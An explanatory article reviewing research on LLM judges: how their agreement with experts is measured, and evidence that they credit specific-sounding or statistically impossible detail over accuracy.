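# Why LLM judges reward specific-sounding writing over accurate writing, and how far their ratings differ from experts' ratings

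## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with experts measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. The text is usually another language model's output, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or, increasingly, a research report, a legal analysis or a policy paper. Human experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics are cheap, but they mostly count the words a text shares with a sample answer, which is a poor guide to the quality of an essay. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the judge as a way to combine the experts' grasp of context with the speed and scale of the metrics.

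An LLM judge's usefulness depends on what its scores measure. A report full of names, figures and citations looks careful even when the details are wrong. A judge that rewards this appearance will rank a confident but fabricated report above a plain, correct summary.

### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives a prompt containing the text to grade and context that explains the task. It then generates its evaluation word by word, like any other reply. The evaluation can be a score, a yes or no, a choice between two texts, or a selection from several options.

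In pointwise grading the judge sees one text at a time. With a typical prompt, such as the one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the judge reads a user's question and one answer, writes a short explanation, and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading it reads two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Some designs forbid ties, and others distinguish ties between good answers from ties between bad ones.

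The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows quickly, from 45 pairs for ten systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences between texts and can shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they asked twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if GPT-4 preferred the same answer both times.

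Either method can include a reference answer, which lets the judge check for a match with a correct answer instead of relying on its own knowledge. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a system's answer, and returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match. Even an imperfect reference can help. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem beforehand and then showed it its own solution as the reference.

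A rubric is a written list of criteria by which the judge scores a text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that models in health care now score responses against criteria that experts have written. A rubric supplies only the facts written into it. The criterion "states the correct dose, 500 mg" tests accuracy, but a text can meet the criterion "supports its claims with data" with invented data. Open-ended analysis seldom comes with a reference answer, so a judge without a search tool must rely on what it retained from training.

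Leaderboards rank models by such scores. AlpacaEval, for example, reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Companies also use the scores to monitor their own products, and Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, describes LLM judges as increasingly the default for evaluating AI systems in enterprise pipelines. Developers also train new models on the scores. In one common method, a judge picks the better text in many pairs, a reward model learns from those picks to output a score, and that score is used to train another model. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) point out in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that leaderboards and training have different requirements, because a leaderboard averages over many texts while training uses each text's score.

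### Specificity and accuracy

Specificity is the amount of exact detail in a text, such as names, numbers, dates and citations. Accuracy is whether the text's claims are true and its inferences are sound. The two vary independently. Suppose a city closed 14 of its 52 public libraries in March 2024, and four reports describe the closures.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Vague** | The city closed some of its libraries. | The city kept all of its libraries open. |
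| **Specific** | The city closed 14 of its 52 libraries in March 2024. | The city closed 23 of its 61 libraries in October 2022. |

The two specific sentences have the same grammar and the same amount of detail, so a judge that sees only the text, without the city's records, can't tell which one is accurate. Correct detail is useful because "14 of its 52" gives a reader more information than "some" and is easier to check and correct. A good grader therefore rewards detail only when it is correct, and a judge that rewards it regardless has a concreteness bias. Accuracy also covers reasoning. A report could give every figure correctly and still wrongly blame the closures for a fall in reading scores that began years earlier.

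The standard prompts combine accuracy and detail into one judgment. The prompts from Zheng and colleagues list "accuracy" and "level of detail" as separate factors but ask for a single rating or verdict, so the output does not show how much each factor affected the result.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which the judge and a human give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the judge doesn't distinguish good texts from bad ones. Suppose experts grade 100 reports and find 90 good and 10 bad, and the judge passes all of them. Agreement is 90%. The judge's true positive rate (the share of good texts it accepts) is 100%, but its true negative rate (the share of bad texts it rejects) is 0%.

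Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the experts say "good" 90% of the time and the judge says it 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa below 0 means agreement is worse than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

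Lopsided labels are common. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users with signs of psychosis, uses kappa because negative labels were expected to dominate. Where labels are more balanced, percent agreement and kappa are closer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the humans agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

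For graded scores, researchers can use weighted kappa, which penalises a three-point gap more than a one-point gap. For more than two raters, they often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It can handle categories, ranks or numerical scores.

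Correlation coefficients ask something else: whether the judge's scores rise when the experts' scores rise. All of them run from −1 to 1.

- Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line.
- Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters.
- Kendall's τ takes every pair of texts and compares the number that both raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

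Suppose experts score five reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores the same reports 4, 5, 3, 5 and 4. Calculating Pearson's r involves multiplying, for each report, the two scores' distances from their raters' averages (3 for the experts, 4.2 for the judge). The products are 0.4, −0.8, 0, 0.8 and −0.4. They sum to zero, so the correlation is 0, as are Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. On their own, the judge's scores look only slightly generous. Comparing them with the experts' scores shows that the judge gave the worst and best reports the same score of 4.

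A judge's scores can also correlate perfectly with experts' scores without matching any of them. If experts give three reports 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, although each of the judge's scores is two points lower. To check for this, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues used both correlation and kappa to compare 54 judges with human raters. They found that 36 judges had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in line with the agreement among the humans.

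Each of these figures depends on which human verdict is used as the standard. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. A judge's score therefore means little without the inter-annotator agreement, which is how much the human raters agree with each other. That agreement also limits how high the judge can be expected to score.

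### Single texts and whole systems

Instance-level agreement compares the judge's ratings with the humans' text by text. System-level agreement averages the scores of each system's texts, ranks the systems by those averages, and compares the judge's ranking with the humans'. System-level agreement is often much higher because averaging cancels errors that fall in both directions, though it doesn't remove errors that always favour the same system.

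Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models correlated at 0.99, and their scores for individual texts correlated at 0.72. The models were easy to rank because they ranged from base models, which can produce incoherent text, to strong reasoning models.

Those figures compare judges only with one another, which is weak evidence that they agree with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) cites an analysis of chatbot comparisons in which twelve LLM judges and a human each voted. When all twelve judges picked the same answer, the human had picked it only 60.6% of the time.

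Han and Kim's own study set five judges against human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots:

| Judge (2026 study) | Kappa, single verdicts | Kendall's τ, ranking of nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna (reasoning off) | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A τ of 0.89 means that the judge ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. A τ of 0.67 means 6 pairs, and 0.17 means 15. A judge that agrees weakly with people on single texts can therefore rank systems well or badly. The kappas slightly understate agreement, because the study excluded human ties but allowed the judges to tie, and every such tie counts as a disagreement.

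Agreement statistics are also imprecise when only a few systems are ranked. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents plan experiments, two experts' ratings of the models correlated at 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.91. If an LLM judge were compared with those experts at system level, it could look excellent or useless by chance.

### The MT-Bench result and its limits

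Much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions on subjects from role play to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then chose between pairs of answers. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often repeated claim that LLM judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other.

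With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with humans falls to 66%, and agreement between humans falls to 63%. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them. Correcting GPT-4's figures for those baselines, as kappa does, gives about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 can agree with humans more often than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that answers A matches two of the three voters. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart.

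For expert analysis, the larger problem is that MT-Bench measured preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one overall choice. A reader who does not know a subject may well prefer a wrong answer, and a judge that predicts this preference then counts as successful. Arena (2026), which runs the voting site Chatbot Arena, began to address the problem in July 2026 with a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by votes.

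An LLM judge's agreement with humans can depend on whether those humans are experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields, but with registered dietitians only 64% of the time and with clinical psychologists 60%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts to 68% and 64%, a gain of about one question in each field. The study is small, but a much broader one, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. It ran 11 models on 20 datasets of human ratings, and on graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts.

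The gap persists in models newer than those of 2024. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and three LLM judges compared the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which AI model was best, but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's τ with the specialists averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which clearly preferred its own answers.

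## Do LLM judges prefer specific details even when the details are false?

Some LLM judges prefer specific details even when the details are false, but the strength of this preference varies by judge. When researchers add detail to the worse of two answers, older models and small models trained specially for grading often switch their preference to that answer, while stronger general-purpose models rarely do. In the related task of weighing conflicting sources, however, strong models can give a source with impossible statistics almost as much influence as one with valid statistics. There is also evidence that some judges are too generous to vague answers.

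Low agreement with experts can't by itself show that LLM judges prefer specific details even when they are false, because a judge can disagree with an expert for many reasons. A direct test needs pairs of answers in which the worse one has more detail.

### The test that named concreteness bias

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) named concreteness bias, which is judges' attraction to specific details such as citations of authorities, numbers and complex terminology. To identify it, they ran six judges, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, on existing test sets, read the pairs that the judges got wrong, and guessed which feature of the wrong answer had attracted them. They then tested each guess on further examples and kept it if most of the models did worse.

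The test set has 80 pairs of answers covering six biases, and 14 of the pairs test concreteness. Each of those 14 has a correct answer and an incorrect one with more detail. All the researchers had to agree on which answer was correct and whether the wrong one showed the intended bias. Judges also favor longer answers, so the researchers edited the pairs until neither answer was twice as long as the other. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 28 concreteness verdicts per judge.

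| Judge (2024 study) | Correct verdicts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 |
| Auto-J 13B (trained to grade) | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12 |
| PandaLM (trained to grade) | 4 |

A judge that guessed would get about 14 right. PandaLM did far worse, so something about the detailed wrong answers led it to choose them. The scores near 14 are harder to interpret, because an unbiased judge that couldn't tell which answer was correct would score about the same. Matching pairs with the details removed would separate the two explanations, but the benchmark has none. It is also very small, and some of its pairs come from the search for mistakes, so the scores do not show how often the bias changes a verdict in ordinary grading.

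GPT-4o scored lower on a closely related test. In 13 other pairs, the user asks for something like a summary but forgets to attach the text. The good answer asks for the text, and the bad one summarises a text that doesn't exist. GPT-4o chose correctly in 13 of 26 verdicts. It could usually reject a detailed answer that was wrong, but it did no better than chance when the alternative to invented content was a request for the missing text.

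Park and colleagues also tried to remove the biases through training. They built 8,504 training pairs in which the bad answer contained a serious error but had qualities that judges like. In 3,062 of them, GPT-4 answered a slightly different question from the one asked, which tends to produce a concrete, polished answer that misses the point. In the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The good answers came from GPT-3.5 or from existing datasets. A model trained on these pairs could no longer rely on polish to identify the better answer.

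This data made little difference to the concreteness bias. Llama 3 8B started with 15 correct verdicts out of 28. Training it on about 268,000 ordinary preference comparisons raised the score to 26, and including the new pairs raised it to 28, so most of the improvement came from the ordinary comparisons. A reward model that already scored 28 fell to 26 when the researchers added the new data. The data helped more with the other biases. With it, the Llama judge's score rose from 35% to 92% on the missing-text pairs and from 66% to 85% on the whole test set.

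### Adding detail to the worse answer

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of detail more directly, in a larger test. They started with 500 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, taking specific details out of the better answer and putting them into the worse one while leaving the rest alone. They then compared each judge's verdicts before and after the change. In their example, about whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, the correct answer says only that 0.9 is greater, while the wrong one says that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90".

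Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer better, so the researchers asked a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare each rewritten pair. They kept the 362 pairs in which it still agreed with the original human choice. Their measure of bias is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting:

sensitivity = verdicts that were right before and wrong after / verdicts that were right before

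A judge that got 300 of the original pairs right and then switched its choice on 30 of them would score 10%. Because the measure ignores pairs the judge got wrong from the start, it separates bias from lack of knowledge better than the 2024 test did. The researchers made similar sets for an assertive tone and for length.

| Judge (2026 study) | Specific detail | Assertive tone | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
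| Kimi K2 | 1.4% | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 11.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 35.3% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus 7B v2 (trained to grade) | 68.6% | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J 13B (trained to grade) | 75.1% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

The effect of added detail varied widely between judges. Auto-J changed three quarters of its correct verdicts when the detail moved to the other answer, while Kimi K2 changed about one in seventy. For the strongest models, length was a much bigger problem than detail. Added citations had an effect of the same order of magnitude as added detail, changing 28.2% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, 5.8% of Kimi K2's and 3.1% of Claude's.

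Reward models also varied. Two recent Skywork models changed about 8% of their correct verdicts when the detail moved, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B changed 38%. The Llama model was only about five percentage points less accurate than the Skywork models on the unmodified pairs, so accuracy on those pairs is a poor guide to whether detail can mislead a judge.

Two features of the design probably make the strong models look somewhat better than they are. First, the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 138 of the 500 pairs. In some of those, the rewriting may have reversed which answer was better, but in others the added detail may have misled Gemini, and removing those pairs takes out the ones most likely to mislead a similar model. Second, the test measures general quality rather than truth. People liked the "worse" answer less, but not always because it was false, and the added details were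 not necessarily false either.

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) search for judges' biases automatically, using answers that are objectively right or wrong. A large "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to make them more tempting, and a smaller model judges them. The teacher then uses the judge's explanations of its mistakes to propose a bias that could account for them. To check a proposed bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the researchers accept the bias as real.

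With Qwen3-8B as the judge, rewriting the wrong answers to be more elaborate raised the error rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. Rewriting them to exploit "numerical bias" raised it from 37.1% to 41.3%. Applying the method to the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers also found a "specificity bias" and a "falsifiability bias", which they define as preferring detailed and specific answers even if these are false or impossible to verify. This definition closely matches concreteness bias, but Qwen2.5-1.5B got 48.6% of the original pairs wrong, so it was practically guessing even before the answers were rewritten.

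This evidence is weaker than the list of named biases suggests. A bias counted if it raised errors at all, and the rise for numerical bias was about 26 pairs. Length also explains much of the effect. In a separate check on another test set, rewritten answers raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting them back to their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Cutting an answer can also remove the added details, so the check doesn't prove that length alone caused the extra errors, but the increase that remained at the original length was only 3 percentage points.

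Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from rewritten answers that had misled the model Qwen3-32B regardless of which answer came first. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original pairs to 74.7% on the new ones, while that of the most resistant judge, Doubao Seed 1.6, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. These results show that an answer designed to mislead one judge often misleads others, but the new pairs combine ten biases, so the effect of specific detail can't be separated from the rest.

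### Sources with impossible statistics

In all of these tests, the judge compares two complete answers to a question. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, June 2026) studies how six models treat false precision when they instead have to combine several sources that disagree. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1.

Each trial was a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same number. In one scenario, an investment team wanted to know what share of a company's customers stay with it. A senior partner, a bank, an in-house analyst and a contact at another firm each gave a figure, and the model had to produce its own best estimate. The other two scenarios concerned the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Pradhan and Goley varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst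 and how the analyst supported the figure. The key results come from trials in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

The analyst's support took six forms. In the investment scenario they looked like this, with the last column giving the range across the six models when Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, with all three scenarios pooled:

| Analyst's support | Example | Chosen as most credible |
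|---|---|---|
| None | About 75%, from "my churn model" | 7–36% |
| Suitable method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts | 62–98% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task | 16–64% |
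| Unsuitable method, fit statistics | The same, with R² = 0.89 | 26–78% |

The narrow interval is impossible because of the sample size. For a share of 75% measured on 2,400 accounts, the usual formula gives a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 percentage points in each direction. The analyst reported a margin of 0.03 points, which would take roughly 8 million accounts. The other scenarios had subtler faults. The advertising experiment covered 14 regions, which can be split into two equal groups in 3,432 ways, so its significance test could not produce a p-value below about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease scenario the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

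When an analyst gave a sensible description of the method along with impossible statistics, models chose that analyst as the most credible source in 76–100% of cases and as the least trustworthy in at most 10%. When the same analyst gave only a figure, models chose it as the most credible in 7–36% of cases. Most of this difference comes from the description of the method, since models chose the analyst 62–98% of the time when the description appeared without any statistics. The fairest way to judge the effect of the false statistics is therefore to compare against the description alone, and that effect varied by model. Adding the statistics raised the analyst's share from 74% to 90% for Haiku and from 62% to 76% for Qwen, hardly changed it for GPT-5.4, OLMo and Sonnet, and lowered it from 97% to 84% for Opus.

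The models' own estimates are stronger evidence that false numbers earn credit. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with an index:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 75%, the others average 46% and the model answers 60.5%, the model has moved halfway from the others' average to the analyst's figure, so the index is 0.5. For Opus, the index was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, and for GPT-5.4 it was 0.58 and 0.48. Averaged over the models, adding impossible statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. If the models had checked the numbers, the impossible ones should have added no influence.

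The effect of impossible statistics also depended on how easy the fault was to spot. Another calculation in the study divides the total influence on the estimate among the four sources. In the investment scenario, where the interval is visibly too narrow, the analyst's share of Opus's estimate was 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. It was also 60% with no statistics. In the disease scenario, the impossible correlation raised the share from 75% to 84%.

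Technical language alone does not reliably make a claim more convincing to a model. In the investment scenario, one analyst claimed to have "normalized against the cohort baseline with a heteroskedasticity adjustment", which sounds technical but is not a way to estimate how many customers stay. Citing an unsuitable method like this had almost no effect on the models' estimates, giving the analyst little more influence than one who offered only a figure. The phrases had more effect on judgments of credibility, especially with OLMo, which chose the analyst 78% of the time when the unsuitable method came with a fit statistic and 9% of the time when the analyst gave no support.

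A lack of statistical knowledge explains only some of these failures. When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. No model identified the problem with the advertising p-value in more than 23% of reviews, and rates for the correlation ranged from 20% to 97%. These rates overstate how well the models could tell flawed claims from valid ones, because under the same instructions they also criticised every valid claim. In the group chat, they seldom raised the problem. Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in its written reasoning 29% of the time, more than any other model, but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

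Pradhan and Goley looked for the same gap inside two of the models, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one scenario could distinguish suitable from unsuitable methods in another. Probes could also distinguish valid from impossible numbers when the model read the claim alone, but did little better than chance when it read the claim in the chat. Telling the models to check the statistics helped only partly. When Sonnet was given a list of the exact checks to make, its index fell by 0.45 for impossible statistics but also by 0.30 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but the description fits GPT-5.4 less well, since its index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones.

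The study tests how models evaluate sources, and its results may not carry over to grading. The models had to produce an estimate, not score the analyst's message as writing. The analyst was also usually the only source to describe a proper method, which is a good reason to trust that source more. A grader of research reports faces a similar problem when a report cites a study with impossible results, but it has different instructions and often a rubric. The study does show that a model able to detect a false number can still give it credit when its attention is on something else.

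### Detail and preference in ordinary comparisons

Tests with deliberately misleading answers show how judges can go wrong, but they don't measure how much detail influences judges in everyday use. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) gave 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets to 21 LLM judges, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each judge chose the better answer overall and also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, one at a time, such as specificity, assertiveness and factual accuracy.

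One part of the study measures how well each attribute predicts which answer the dataset labels as better. These labels come from people, AI systems or benchmark answer keys. The researchers calculate how often the answer with more of an attribute is labelled better, and define the attribute's strength as the distance of that share from 50%. If the more specific answer is labelled better 64.1% of the time, specificity has a strength of 0.141.

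A second part asks which attributes predict a judge's own choices. For each judge, the researchers fitted the model

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if its verdict was unclear or changed with the order of the answers. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A large weight w means the attribute helps predict the judge's choice when the other 86 are held fixed. The table gives the average size of the weights, scaled so that a typical attribute has a weight of 1.

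| Attribute | Strength, dataset labels | Weight, judges' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 0.288 | 3.94 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.237 | 1.15 |
| Assertiveness | 0.149 | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 0.141 | 0.59 |
| Verbosity | 0.087 | 0.80 |
| Acknowledged limitations | 0.085 | 1.04 |

More specific and more assertive answers tend to win. Longer answers and answers that admit their limits also tend to win, but less often. These figures are all correlations. Good answers often contain more detail because their writers know more, so a strength of 0.141 could arise without anyone valuing detail for its own sake. The strengths also describe the datasets' labels rather than the judges' choices, and they vary between datasets. The longer answer was the labelled winner 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

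The weights describe the judges, and a correct final answer had almost seven times the weight of specificity. But "correct" here means that the judge believed the answer was correct. If false details make an answer seem more accurate, their effect would appear under accuracy instead of specificity. Specificity also overlaps with attributes such as depth and informativeness, so some of its effect can be counted under them. The table gives only the size of each weight, so it doesn't show whether judges reward or punish an attribute.

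LLM judges can identify the more detailed answer easily and consistently, but they often disagree about which answer is more accurate. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 89.7% of the time on which answer was more specific, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. These figures leave out comparisons in which either judge gave an unclear verdict or changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, which happened far more often for accuracy. A judge that cannot determine whether an answer is true could rely on detail instead, although Cao and colleagues did not test whether judges do this.

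The grading format changes how much an assertive tone affects an LLM judge's ratings. In a study from a 2026 workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a judge comparing two equally correct answers picked the more assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases (99.7%). When the same judge scored answers one at a time, its scores for the two kinds did not differ meaningfully.

These results are compatible because a pairwise verdict records which answer the judge preferred but not by how much. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny preference for confident wording can decide every comparison, though it may be too small to change a score on a ten-point scale. The study therefore shows that the preference is extremely consistent, but not that it is strong enough to outweigh an error. An assertive but wrong answer would be a harder test. In the 2026 benchmark of rewritten answers,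 where tone competed with quality, an assertive tone reversed only 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts.

### Judges that favour vague answers

By contrast, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on models that predict human preferences, found that these models favour vague answers more than people do. The researchers compared answers with and without an exaggerated amount of each of five features of chatbot writing: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For the five features combined, the models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases.

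The paper also examined the preference data from which such models learn. On average, the five features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clearly positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). These averages don't show how much of the difference comes from vagueness. Still, the five features include both jargon and vagueness, and if judges simply preferred more specific writing, we would expect them to favor jargon and disfavor vagueness.

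A Korean study of legal answers about statutes found a similar problem in a judge that was given a reference answer. The judge passed answers that were too generic and penalised details that did not appear in the reference. Both errors are serious in law, because a generic answer may omit the condition that decides a case, and a detail missing from the reference may be a correct exception. To tell such an exception from an invented one, the judge would have to recall the statute or look it up.

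Unlike the others, this study used a reference answer. When a judge looks for matches with a reference, any detail missing from the reference becomes suspect, even if it is true. A reference answer can therefore reduce the reward for invented details while also penalizing correct ones.

### Could apparent coverage explain both patterns?

One possible explanation is that judges reward apparent coverage. They may give credit when each part expected of a good answer seems to be present, without checking its content closely. This is an interpretation, since none of these studies measured coverage separately from detail.

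This explanation fits several of the results. An impossible confidence interval earns nearly the same credit as a valid one because it appears where a reader expects an interval. A generic legal answer can pass by mentioning every expected topic without saying anything definite about any of them. In the missing-text pairs, an invented summary looks like a response to the request, while a question about the missing text does not.

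Coverage explains other results less well. An unsuitable statistical method also fills the place of a method, yet it hardly changed the models' estimates, so the models must respond at least to whether a part looks appropriate. Coverage can explain why details outside a reference answer earn no credit, but not why a judge would subtract marks for them. It doesn't explain the results for assertive answers, which were no more complete than their rivals. It also can't easily explain why the weakest judges changed which answer they preferred when researchers moved only the detail from one answer to the other. Those judges seem to respond to detail itself. Coverage may better describe stronger judges, which mostly kept their preferences when the detail moved.

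An experiment could separate the two explanations. Suppose a question asks how many libraries a city closed, when it closed them and why, and a judge scores three answers. The first covers all three points in vague but true terms. The second gives the correct, exact number and date but omits the reason. The third covers all three points with exact but false details. A judge that rewards coverage would rank the second answer last, a judge with a concreteness bias would rank the first last, and a judge that checks the facts would rank the third last.

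## Why does precise-sounding text earn credit that nobody has checked?

The best-supported reason is that LLM judges often cannot tell whether a claim is true, and many then assume that most of what they read is correct. Prompts that list detail as a merit may add to the effect, as may a preference for familiar-looking text or the human habit of trusting exact figures, which judges could pick up from preference data. The evidence for these other causes is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

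### Judges often cannot check

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM judge can grade answers to a question that it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease would appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected 1,200 responses from six models. Experts graded every response three times and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

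Five of the six models also served as judges and were told to grade only correctness. The experts had graded these models' answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts when it graded one response at a time.

| Judge (2025 study) | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
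|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges were much worse at grading responses to questions they had got wrong themselves than to questions they had got right, and Yi did poorly on both. The questions they got wrong were probably harder, but the judges graded the same responses well once they had the expert's answer, so their problem was not knowing the answer. With a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was even higher on the questions it had failed than on the others, perhaps because most responses to the easier questions were correct, which raises chance agreement and lowers kappa.

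A judge's own answer is a poor substitute for an expert's. When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. So having a judge solve the problem first, which helped GPT-4 with maths in 2023, works only if the judge's solution is right. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's published reference answers, which had a wrong result or invalid reasoning for 15 of the 40 questions that Krumdick and colleagues reused.

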